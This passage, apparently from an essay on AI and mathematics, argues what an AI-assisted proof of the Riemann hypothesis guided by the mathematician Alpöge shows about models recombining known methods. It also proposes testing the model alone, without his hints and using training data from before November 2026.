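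The proof weakens the claim that recombination cannot reach deep results, whether or not its methods are new. If it arranges known methods in a new way, recombination has solved the problem that mathematicians most often named as deep. If it contains a new kind of mathematics, AI helped to produce that mathematics. A sceptic cannot easily say that the problem was easier than it looked, as Gowers suspected of the unit distance conjecture, because mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Shortly before the announcement, expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

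A sceptic can still argue that the decisive combination was Alpöge's. He had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he recognised that Stepanov's method might apply. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a model can do with expert guidance, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone. Researchers could test the latter by giving the problem to a model whose training data ends before November 2026, without Alpöge's hints or web access. This test would be fairer than a similar one for the unit distance conjecture, where knowing the outcome would lead the model to look for a counterexample. Nearly everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true reveals very little about how to prove it.
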